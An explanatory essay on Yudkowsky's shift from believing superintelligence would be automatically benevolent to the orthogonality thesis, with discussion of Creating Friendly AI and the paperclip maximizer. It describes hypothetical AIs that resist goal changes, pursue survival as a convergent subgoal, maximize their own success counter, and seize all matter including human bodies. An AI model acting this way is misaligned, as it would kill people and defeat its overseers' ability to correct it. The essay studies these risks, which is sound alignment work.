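# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early arguments that intelligence and goals are independent

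## The belief that a superintelligence would be good, and how Yudkowsky gave it up

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In essays of 2008 he argued that the designers of a machine far more intelligent than any human would have to give it good goals, because intelligence alone would not make it good. In the late 1990s he had been so confident that intelligence would make such a machine good that he wanted somebody to build one as fast as possible. He gave up that belief gradually in the early 2000s.

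A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at predicting the world and choosing actions that achieve its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm, like many other researchers, are concerned that people might be unable to stop such a mind from achieving its goals, and that the result could be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. "Goals" here means final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, rather than subgoals, which it wants only because it expects them to serve a final goal.

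### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Yudkowsky's later position its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal.

Bostrom argues briefly that intelligence and goals are independent. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for the best means can serve any end. People overlook this because the minds they know are human, and human minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. An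 artificial mind need not share any human motives. Bostrom can easily conceive of one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as it can, and he thinks such a mind would be easier to build than one with human values.

He allows some exceptions. A very dim system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked.

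Much depends on how intelligence is defined. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is. The man could still plan superbly, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do. Defining "rational" to include moral insight therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence would have any.

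David Hume held in the eighteenth century that reason alone sets no goals. In his view, a belief, even one about what is good, moves nobody to act without some desire. Bostrom draws support from Hume, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a superintelligence might have other desires strong enough to override them, might never form those beliefs, or might have a mind so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires.

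### From intelligence to benevolence

The opposing view comes down to a short argument:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence, being far better than humans at finding things out, would discover these truths.
3. Whoever discovers a moral truth acts on it.
4. A superintelligence would therefore act morally.

Philosophers call the first premise moral realism. The premise about action is a strong form of motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right thereby has at least some motive to do it. The conclusion requires a motive that outweighs competing ones, because a machine with a slight inclination to spare people and a much stronger one to make paperclips would make paperclips.

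Yudkowsky later included his rejection of internalism in his own summary of the orthogonality thesis: "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false." The economist Bryan Caplan replied that he agreed AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge, and he assumed that it all meant roughly the same thing (Caplan 2016). The two claims are not quite the same, because Bostrom can accept that moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them and still deny that AIs are automatically nice. An AI that plans superbly might lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires.

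J. Storrs Hall sets out many of the belief's attractions in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*. Among humans, Hall says, criminality falls as IQ rises. Lying and stealing help you only in the short term, and smarter people are more likely to see this. A machine with no fixed lifespan would have a very long future to consider. It could read all of moral philosophy and understand it better than we do, and it need not inherit sexual jealousy or our readiness to let authority override conscience. Even a machine far more productive than we are would gain by trading with us.

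Much of this shows that decency is in an agent's interest, which gives a machine reason to be decent for as long as that remains true. Hall sees the difficulty and warns that large disparities of ability among AIs could remove the pressure towards reciprocity, and that an AI built without a conscience would be a "superhuman psychopath". His hope depends partly on people building a conscience into AIs.

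The belief attracted the young Yudkowsky for more personal reasons. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that his parents responded to his questions about religion by telling him that experience mattered more than intelligence, and he concluded that people who played intelligence down did not understand it. When someone told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were making the same mistake. He had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and he thought a chimpanzee could not understand the prisoner's dilemma. He was sure that superintelligence would imply "supermorality".

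In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions of this belief. Some people have a great moral principle in mind and think nobody needs to program it into an AI, because any AI must inevitably conclude it. His example is the novelist John C. Wright, who devoted tens of pages of a novel to a universal morality that must persuade any AI. Others name no principle, but hope that an AI will arrive at virtue on its own if it isn't constrained by flawed humans who want slaves. Yudkowsky thinks this second hope has the better motive, but he rejects it too. He lists "Eliezer1996", his younger self, among the people who held it.

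### What Yudkowsky believed from 1996 to 2000

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky describes borrowing Vernor Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading in it that history would reach a "singularity", a point beyond which our models of the world fail. He knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, on 18 November 1996, he announced his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, which offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

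Two weeks later, Yudkowsky explained the word "interim" in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), a mailing-list reply to a sceptic. He argued that people justify one goal by another. You cross the room to fetch a tissue, you want the tissue to blow your nose, and you blow your nose to stop an itch. Every such chain ends in wants that evolution or upbringing put there, and nothing justifies those. A mind that questions all its goals, as he thought a superintelligence automatically would, must therefore form the idea of a goal that justifies itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life, compared it to a First Cause, and held that it would be the same for every observer. A mind that had not yet found it would take finding it as its interim goal. He concluded, "So yeah, the Powers will be ethical", using "Powers" to mean superintelligences.

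Whether the Powers will be ethical depends, he says in passing, on whether such a Meaning can override the goals already built into them. He gives no reason in the post to think that it can. He does warn programmers against anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which might backfire. So the label he later chose for himself fits only in part. He named no moral principle and wanted the AI free, but he also thought that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be driven to ask the same question and would be bound by the same answer.

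Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, tried to supply the missing reason. He argued that truths are more stable than lies as a mind grows more intelligent, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He expected a self-improving AI, which rewrites itself many times, to reach a well-justified goal again at each stage, whereas an arbitrary goal that faded once would not come back. He gave an 85% chance that at some level of intelligence justified goals become certain to prevail, at least in AIs that humans could design, and thought they were nearly certain to prevail even if no such level exists. He rated it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence might keep arbitrary goals programmed by humans.

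The mistake is to treat an arbitrary goal like a false belief. Intelligence corrects false beliefs because they conflict with evidence, but a desire for paperclips makes no prediction that evidence could contradict. An AI that wants paperclips also has a reason to keep that desire when it rewrites itself, since a successor without it would make fewer paperclips. In 2012, Bostrom made the general point that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.

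By 1998 Yudkowsky had also stopped promising that the outcome would be good for people. He admitted that when he had said the Powers would be ethical, he had no idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for spare atoms. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force.

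In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs a 1997 argument for hurrying to build a superintelligence. It relies on expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this argument, if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than any other, so that possibility doesn't affect the calculation. We can therefore act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover it, so we need a superintelligence to do so. The reply to the objection that the superintelligence would wipe us out is that either wiping us out is right, or nothing is right and building the machine is no worse than leaving it unbuilt.

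Yudkowsky says he does not trust his memory of this, but it matches what he wrote at the time. In *Singularity Analysis* he gives a "moderate probability" that a superintelligence would find that all goals have zero value and become inactive, and he says this possibility cancels out of his calculations.

The cancelling is sound if there are only two possibilities. Either nothing matters, with probability *q*, or something matters and a superintelligence would act on it, with probability *p* and a gain *G* from building one. The expected benefit of building is then *pG* + *q* × 0, which is positive however small *p* is. But it is also possible that something matters and the superintelligence would not act on it. If this has probability *r* and would cause a loss *L*, the expected benefit becomes *pG* − *rL*, and haste may be the worst policy available. Yudkowsky had put *r* at or near zero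 without arguing for it. In 2008 he explained that he had thought of "should" as a pure compelling force, so that any mind that derived a "should" would be bound by it. He had never noticed that he was assuming that whatever compels every mind is also what people mean by "right".

He also had practical reasons for haste. Many lives were at stake, and he feared that weapons made by nanotechnology would arrive before superintelligence and destroy intelligent life on Earth. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he writes that his strategy in those years was to get any superintelligence at all, using any method that seemed as if it might work, and preferably all of them at once. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". On 1 January 2000 he announced *The Plan to Singularity*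 (2000), a scheme for using open-source development to start an AI industry. The target date was 2010.

### What changed his mind

According to Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), the change began in 2000 with a small worry that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. On his premises, he could reply that if nothing is right, then respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with that preference would have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival one, and he had prided himself on showing that nobody had a justified conflict of interest over superintelligence. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die even if life was meaningless. So he began specifying a fallback morality, in case superintelligences turned out to get no motives from pure logic.

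This consideration was an odd turning point, because it does not refute the belief that a superintelligence would be good, and Yudkowsky continued to hold that belief. But it gave him a reason to work out in technical detail how anyone could put a morality into a machine. He considered that work important and his reason for doing it unimportant.

On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky announced "Friendly AI", an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), his study of how to design a benevolent goal system. He had begun it the previous September as a small subpaper, and it was now more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. Even so, by his later account, he regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He dropped the open-source scheme but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money, and in 2002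 he still thought the 1997 plan might have worked.

Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he gave up his old view when he grasped the general idea of an optimization process. He had been writing about natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Then, for a science-fiction story he never finished, he invented a physical effect that reached backwards in time. C had to happen, so B had to happen before it, and A before that. The device in the story had no thoughts or desires. Comparing the three cases, he saw that each was a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

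It makes little sense to ask whether the device in the story will have the wisdom to judge its goals, or will realize that they are not what its makers meant, though it is easy to wonder this about a mind. Yudkowsky now pictured a superintelligence as a model linking actions to outcomes, together with a utility function, a rule that scores the outcomes. With a different function, the same machinery would steer the future somewhere else. Looking back at his 1997 design, he saw that it would have killed everyone and turned all it could reach into generic tools, such as computers without programs and stored energy without a use, as one would expect from a machine that prepares for a goal it never finds.

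Roko, a commenter on the post, objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become such optimizers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximize expected utility but stood by the insight. A single possible optimizer with bad goals is enough to refute the claim that *every* superintelligence must be good. Roko's objection matters more for predicting what sort of AI people will build.

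A reader's comment elsewhere gives a tidier account of the reversal, based on a thought experiment. Two superintelligences are identical except that a gnome sits at the start of one's decision algorithm and changes every goal from maximizing value to minimizing it. The two are equally intelligent but do opposite things, so intelligence cannot guarantee good conduct. According to the comment, this thought experiment changed Yudkowsky's mind in the early 2000s, and he coined the term "Friendly AI" at the same time.

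Yudkowsky's own account doesn't mention a gnome. The closest figure is the "little gray man" in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, who climbs out from under a transistor and flips its output from assent to non-assent. Yudkowsky uses him to make a point about minds in general, not to explain his own change of mind. The comment also gets the order wrong. Yudkowsky was already working on "Friendly AI" in September 2000, and he says his old view collapsed after a paper he was writing in 2002. The gnome is still a fair picture of the logic, since he swaps one utility function for another.

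The exact year is less certain. Yudkowsky says he is not sure of the order of events, and one commenter remembered most of it as about a year earlier. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) quotes him as saying that he realized in "late 2002" that building a Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. Yudkowsky had certainly given up the belief by 29 December 2004, when he wrote in a mailing-list post that "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) was one of his past mistakes.

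### The texts by date

The forum LessWrong later reran the 2008 posts, and its notices for *My Childhood Death Spiral*, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* and *My Naturalistic Awakening* give their original dates. Yudkowsky wrote all the texts below except the last.

- 18 November 1996: announcement of *Staring Into the Singularity*, with the interim meaning of life.
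- 3 December 1996: *Re: Singularity-worship*, on why "the Powers will be ethical".
- 1998: *Singularity Analysis*, on why arbitrary goals would not last.
- September 1998: *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, on reading Vinge.
- 1999, updated 2000: *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, on humanity's successors.
- 1 January 2000: *The Plan to Singularity*, the open-source scheme.
- 18 April 2001: announcement of "Friendly AI", the version for open commentary.
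- 2001: *Creating Friendly AI*, on the design of benevolent goal systems.
- 29 December 2004: mailing-list post admitting the old mistake.
- 26 June 2008: *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, with the two versions of the hope.
- 15 September 2008: *My Childhood Death Spiral*, on how he came to the belief.
- Between 15 and 23 September 2008: *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the argument of 1997.
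- 23 September 2008: *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on the worry of 2000.
- 24 September 2008: *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, on his slow retreat.
- 25 September 2008: *My Naturalistic Awakening*, on optimization processes.
- 30 September 2008: *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on the decision to stop and rethink.
- May 2012: Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, which names the orthogonality thesis.

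## Goals have to be built in: Creating Friendly AI and the paperclip maximizer

The Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. Much of it concerns the practical question of where a mind built from scratch gets its goals. Yudkowsky answers that they come from whoever builds it, and that a machine has no hidden wants of its own. He meant this partly as reassurance for readers who feared a robot rebellion, but it also means there is no reason to expect a machine to be kind unless someone makes it so.

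### How actions get their value

Yudkowsky describes a mind that pictures both how the world is and how it wants the world to be, and chooses actions that it predicts will turn the first into the second. He calls its final goals "supergoals". The mind values everything else for the results it predicts. If it wants A and expects B to lead to A, it also wants B, for as long as both conditions hold.

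He gives a numerical example. A mind is deciding whether to do A. Doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing it is worth 8.94, so the mind chooses A. The net value of A is the difference, 14.81. Suppose some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A. E is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29, though the mind doesn't value E for its own sake. If one of the goals behind A later changes, so that doing A is worth only 19, the net value of A drops to 10.06 and the value of E automatically drops to 8.35.

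The calculation assumes that A won't happen without E. If A had a 50% chance of happening anyway, E would add only 33 percentage points and would be worth about 4.89.

An action that achieves a subgoal doesn't always serve the final goal. Being at the station usually gets you to work, but walking there at midnight doesn't if no trains are running, so a good reasoner gives that walk no value. In principle, a mind with enough computing power could do without subgoals and predict how well each possible action would serve its final goals.

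In a Friendly AI of this kind, Friendliness is the only final goal. The AI improves itself because it expects a better version of itself to do more good. It doesn't have to suppress an urge to do harm, because only plans that serve Friendliness appeal to it.

What such a mind does therefore depends on both what it wants and what it believes. A mind that wants a wet sponge and knows what water does will put the sponge in water. If it instead believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. A mind that wants a burnt sponge but believes that water burns sponges will put the sponge in water, just as the first mind did. Once it learns what fire and water do, it will burn the sponge instead, because learning corrects its beliefs without changing what it wants.

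This is a small-scale version of the orthogonality thesis. (The book's glossary defines "orthogonal" as describing variables that can change independently, but doesn't apply the word to intelligence and goals.) But the example assumes some of what it illustrates, because no fact about sponges gives anyone a reason to want them wet. Someone who thinks that learning moral facts makes you want to act on them can accept the sponge example and deny that it carries over to morality.

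Yudkowsky also wanted a Friendly AI's goals to be open to correction. In his design, the AI treats its current goals as an estimate of what Friendliness is. When a programmer types "You have been Friendly", the AI takes this as evidence about Friendliness, just as it would take a thermometer reading as evidence about the temperature. Such an AI could discover that it had been wrong about its purpose, but only because its builders had made it aim at something outside its current goals.

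### Why human drives don't appear by themselves

Yudkowsky argues that people expect machines to have human wants because the only minds our ancestors had to understand were human. We evolved to make automatic assumptions about other minds, and we still make them when the mind is a computer. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, by the nanotechnology writer Drexler (2025), starts from the same observation, that every intelligence we have known arose through biological evolution.

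Human drives are what biologists call complex adaptations. They have many parts that work together, which evolved by natural selection over millions of years because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Yudkowsky says that such adaptations don't appear in source code on their own.

Yudkowsky's main example is retaliation. A human who is punched in the nose gets a rush of adrenaline and hits back without thinking. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it would realize that the fist would follow it, and it might ask whether there was some reason it needed to be punched. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, that people are less likely to hit those who hit back, and that retaliation would serve a goal it already had. He also imagines someone who hates a traffic-control AI and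 removes a gigabyte of its memory. The AI can see that it will now be worse at modelling traffic, but Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to guess that the attacker was targeting "the AI" rather than the traffic.

An AI could work all this out and decide that hitting back was useful. Retaliation would then be a subgoal, which the AI would drop whenever it stopped being useful. People kept telling Yudkowsky that the AI would surely turn such a useful habit into an instinct, because instincts are faster. He replies that this makes sense for brains, whose neurons fire about 200 times a second. An AI on a processor running at two billion ticks a second would save perhaps 1% of the time, or only 0.01%, but it would sometimes hit people when its own goals gave it reason not to.

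Yudkowsky treats selfishness the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved minds have goals centred on themselves. A machine has no such history. He says that a young Friendly AI, asked about its own welfare, would answer, "The welfare of what?" It would look after its memory and code if they helped it achieve its goals, just as Yudkowsky found his own computer useful without caring about its welfare for its own sake.

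A subtler objection is that any mind that keeps score will end up caring about the score. On this view, an AI with a counter that records how many goals it has achieved will fill the solar system with hardware to store a bigger number. Yudkowsky replies that if a sign of success always replaced success, then the *belief* that the counter was high should replace the counter. More importantly, an AI judges possible futures by the goals it has now. If it wants people to be well, it will see a future with a huge number on the counter and nobody helped as a failure. This reply works only if the AI's goals are about the outside world, since an AI whose builders accidentally gave it the goal of raising the counter would do exactly that.

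Yudkowsky used the argument from adaptations mainly against fears of resentment and revolt, but it applies just as well to compassion and loyalty, which also evolved. Any intelligent agent has reason to stay on good terms with others about as powerful as itself, and he says this is true even of an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. Humans also stay loyal to friends who are no longer useful. He suspects that this is because loyal friends did better in the ancestral environment, and an AI would have such loyalty only if somebody built it in. The gains from trade that Hall described give a machine no reason to spare us once it finds a better use for our resources.

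The argument is about what appears *unprompted*, but human traits could get into a machine in other ways. People might evolve AIs in competition with one another, though Yudkowsky replies that this would reproduce a particular human instinct only if they also reproduced the selection pressure behind it. An AI might also copy us. In a footnote, he imagines a fairly stupid AI that picks up the idea of punching back from human literature, or else bursts into tears and accuses its attacker of not loving it any more. Copying matters much more now than it did in 2001, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. An AI could pick up kindness this way as well as spite, but it could also learn how kind people talk without wanting what they want.

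### Harm without malice

A machine without human vices can still be dangerous. In another footnote, Yudkowsky imagines a traffic-control AI that regards congestion as bad in itself. A Friendly AI would reduce congestion because people want to get places on time, but this one might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. It would not be a fanatic, he says, but an "ordinary, everyday traffic controller to whom it has never occurred" that running people over is bad.

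His larger example is the Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was open in 2001. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky sees two ways this could happen.

One is a planning mistake, in which the AI wants the proof only because people want it, but fails to foresee that they would rather be alive. This is like taking the bottom block from a tower to put it on top. Yudkowsky expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs become more intelligent, since an AI that could take apart the solar system would also be intelligent enough to notice the people in it. Programmers could also have the AI check how many grams of matter a plan affects, and think longer about plans that affect a lot.

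The other is that the programmers make the proof a *final* goal. They want it for the sake of other things, and not enough to kill six billion people, but they don't build that context into the AI. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the AI isn't making a mistake by its own standards. Yudkowsky thought only "sheer gibbering stupidity" could lead anyone to do this openly, but he admitted that people who worried about controlling AIs were constantly proposing milder versions of it.

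Killing people could serve a great many final goals, because the same subgoals are useful for most of them. Yudkowsky calls these "convergent subgoals". An AI with almost any goal has reason to want capable agents with that goal to exist in future. The simplest way to ensure this is to survive and become more capable itself, though another AI with the same goal would do just as well. An AI whose goal is to shut itself down won't try to survive, and an AI that has achieved its goal in a way nobody can undo has no further reason to. But if more computing power would help even slightly, and nothing in the AI's goals counts against destroying what is already there, it has reason to use all the matter it can get, including human bodies.

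Even so, Yudkowsky wrote that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". A Friendly AI would adopt a subgoal only where it served Friendliness, so it would have no reason to take people apart. In the later summary that Caplan replied to in 2016, the same idea comes second, after the orthogonality thesis. There, a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but it can make paperclips out of your atoms. The two statements are consistent because only the first assumes an AI with the right goals. By the time of the second, Yudkowsky had become much less confident that people would build such an AI.

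### Could a machine reason its way to the right goals?

In the book's glossary, Yudkowsky defines "objective morality" as a set of purely factual statements that would convince any general intelligence to pursue a particular final goal, even an intelligence that had never wanted anything. In a stronger version, the statements would also convert an intelligence that wanted the opposite. He says objective morality probably doesn't exist. He thinks this can be proved, but he isn't entirely sure, because the same proof would show that the universe had no First Cause.

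The argument starts from a rule that Yudkowsky thinks people find very natural, which is that nothing can be more valid than what caused it. Your goals came from your genes and upbringing, your genes came from natural selection, and if you go back far enough there was only matter, with no valid goals anywhere. So either something valid once came from something that wasn't, or no goal is valid. To avoid this choice, we would need what he calls "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", a chain of reasoning that gives goals to a mind that had none. But ordinary causes raise the same puzzle, since things exist even though it is hard to see how anything got started if every effect needs an earlier cause.

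Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that anything goes, because if the rule abolishes all reasons, it also abolishes the reason for following it. A Friendly AI would keep its goals stable through "renormalization", which means using its whole philosophy to judge each part of it, including how that part got there, and throwing out whatever looks arbitrary. Yudkowsky admits that this is less than people want. If you deleted the AI's Friendly philosophy completely, a record of what its programmers had said would not bring it back. He hopes the AI would then shut down in an orderly way.

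This definition of objective morality combines moral realism with a strong form of internalism, so a realist who rejects internalism could agree with Yudkowsky that nothing meets it. In 2008 he made a fuller case that no argument persuades every possible mind.

The passage also doesn't fully fit his later recollection that Friendly AI was only a contingency plan at the time. In the book he says he had spent a year or two relying entirely on the possibility of objective morality, but had come to think some things could be worth wanting without it. He had therefore already moved partly away from his old view by June 2001.

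### How much work would it take?

The book differs most from Yudkowsky's later work in its optimism. Yudkowsky predicted that even a rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He expected everything to go wrong, out of professional habit, but hoped to look back and find that "the issue was never in doubt".

Yudkowsky was confident because he expected the AI to correct its makers' mistakes. The programmers would only have to build an AI that wanted to get morality right, without getting it right themselves, and the AI would get better at this as it became more intelligent. He also expected errors to show up early, as small failures in the laboratory. But he allowed that, with enough computing power, people might evolve AIs without understanding them, and Friendliness could then take up most of the programmers' effort.

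Within about two years, he came to think the task was harder and more dangerous. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), about Yudkowsky's renamed institute, one speaker treats as an open question how much more work it takes to make an AI Friendly once you know how to make an AI at all. The speaker also wonders how many designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse than an AI that makes paperclips.

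### The paperclip maximizer

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any qualities besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't present this as a new idea or say how an AI would come to have such a goal.

That summer Bostrom (2003) used the same example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden. He allows that if ethics is partly a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence would be better at it than we are, but its designers would still have to choose its original motives. He thinks it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have making paperclips as its only goal and to resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines a superintelligence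 whose well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom cites *Creating Friendly AI* when he says that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. He argues that an AI that starts out friendly will choose to stay friendly, because a friend who wants to become someone who will hurt you is not your friend. He takes this as a reason to give a superintelligence one clearly defined top goal. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had listed preserving the AI's current goals among the convergent subgoals to *avoid*, because an AI that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. The paperclip maximizer is a good example of this worry, since it protects its goal just as a friendly AI would.

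It isn't clear who thought of paperclips first. Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, but Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it, and he credits nobody for the example. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that as far as he knew the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his to a mailing list, and nobody seems to have found one.

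People also disagree about what the example means. Many picture a factory owner who tells an AI to make paperclips and gets far too many. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case in which the builders try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. By his later account, the "paperclips" were tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy this goal most efficiently, which is why the entry now calls them squiggles. The March 2003 message fits either reading, and Bostrom's paper does too, to some extent, because a "big mistake" in designing a goal system need not be an instruction to make paperclips.

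The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the builders gave the AI the wrong goal, as with the traffic controller and the final-goal version of the Riemann catastrophe, they need to describe what they want more carefully. Even a perfect description would not have helped if training produced a goal that nobody asked for, because the AI never adopted the goal described. The AI that comes to value its own counter is closer to this second kind of failure.

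The paperclip maximizer shows that we can describe a very intelligent agent with a worthless goal without contradiction. It won't persuade someone who thinks any real intelligence would reject such a goal, since that person will deny that such an agent could exist. The argument against that view comes from the account of goal systems, in which skill at planning doesn't depend on what the plans are for.

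The example doesn't show that such an AI is likely, either. According to an older version of LessWrong's entry *Paperclip maximizer*, the example uses paperclips partly because nobody is likely to build such a machine. The current entry draws a much stronger conclusion, that a general AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent would be almost as dangerous as one designed to be malevolent. Supporting that conclusion would require showing that AIs will tend to end up with goals that leave no room for us, and that some will be powerful enough to act on those goals.

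## The space of possible minds and the case against universally compelling arguments

In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky wrote several short posts against claims about every possible mind, such as the claim that no real intelligence would want only paperclips. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, posted on 25 June, is about how much minds could differ. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, posted the next day, is about whether any argument could persuade all of them.

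### A map of possible minds

People often asked Yudkowsky what AIs would be like. He called this a trick question because he didn't think AIs formed a natural class, a group whose members have enough in common that you can learn about one by studying another. He compared having the word "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. Humans do form a natural class because they all have the same brain architecture.

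He asks readers to picture the space of possible minds as a sphere in which all humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which may be much more intelligent than we are but are still people in our sense. A larger region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds all other possible minds, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection is in that space but outside the sphere, because it produces complicated designs without being a mind.

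In his draft chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) explains why human minds are only a small dot in the space of possible minds. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and each gene independently occurs in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the adaptation would hardly ever help anyone. Complicated machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, so people differ only in small ways. AIs have no shared ancestry, and he says two AI designs might have less in common with each other than you have with a petunia.

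He mentions petunias because plants and animals share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. A commenter on the June post agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought the ATP synthase example was a bad argument for it, because ATP synthase is only a building block. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than an English novel is like a Russian one. The commenter is right that shared parts don't show a shared way of thinking. This criticism doesn't undermine the argument from ten genes, but that argument only explains why humans are alike, not how different AIs will be.

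The chapter also describes the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster sometimes carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her, forgetting that it depends on who is looking. The artist probably never reasoned that giant insects find women attractive. If you object, the artist may answer that an intelligent insect would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer skin to shell. But an insect that likes shells has no reason to want to stop liking them. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove", because the artist no longer assumes that the insect shares the human preference, but still assumes that this preference gives the insect a reason to change its own.

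People who hope that a superintelligence would see how pointless paperclips are and pick a better goal seem to be making the same mistake. A moral realist will reply that moral value, unlike sex appeal, doesn't depend on the observer. The monster example shows how easily people attribute their own tastes to other minds, but it can't show that morality is one of those tastes.

### What the counting shows

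Yudkowsky begins his case against generalizing about minds by counting possible minds. He considers only those whose makeup fits into a trillion bits (0s or 1s). A statement that *all* these minds do something then has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a statement that *at least one* does it has as many chances to be true.

Suppose, as a smaller case, that each string of ten bits or fewer describes a mind. There are 2,047 such strings, counting the empty one. If each mind independently has a 1% chance of lacking compassion, the chance that all of them have it is 0.99^2,047, or about one in a billion. "All minds are compassionate" is therefore almost certainly false, even though about 99% of these minds are compassionate and a mind picked at random is very likely to be. Allowing strings of up to a trillion bits makes the universal statement even less likely to be true,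 but about 99% of the minds would still be compassionate.

The calculation also assumes that the minds vary independently, which is false for any trait that follows from being a mind at all. For example, no mind describable in a trillion bits can finish listing the prime numbers, because the list has no end. That generalization is no more likely to be false when there are more minds. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, since he claims only that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property". But some of his opponents think that a highly intelligent mind without benevolence is equally impossible. The number of possible minds supports his conclusion only if we already have some other reason to think that a mind can be highly intelligent without being benevolent.

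Yudkowsky warns against defending a generalization about minds by declaring that any counterexample is "by definition" not a mind. This is fair, but as another commenter complained, he doesn't define a mind himself. He counts human brains as minds, excludes natural selection, and is unsure about AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power.

### Building a mind that disagrees

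*No Universally Compelling Arguments* repeats the counting argument and adds a better one about how minds work. A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept. Yudkowsky thinks people believe in such arguments because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that reads the mind's code and can overrule it. If that were so, programming an AI would be like instructing a servant, who may refuse an unreasonable order. But a computer has nothing behind the program to judge it. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." Programmers can build an AI that reviews its own code, but the part that does the reviewing is also something they built.

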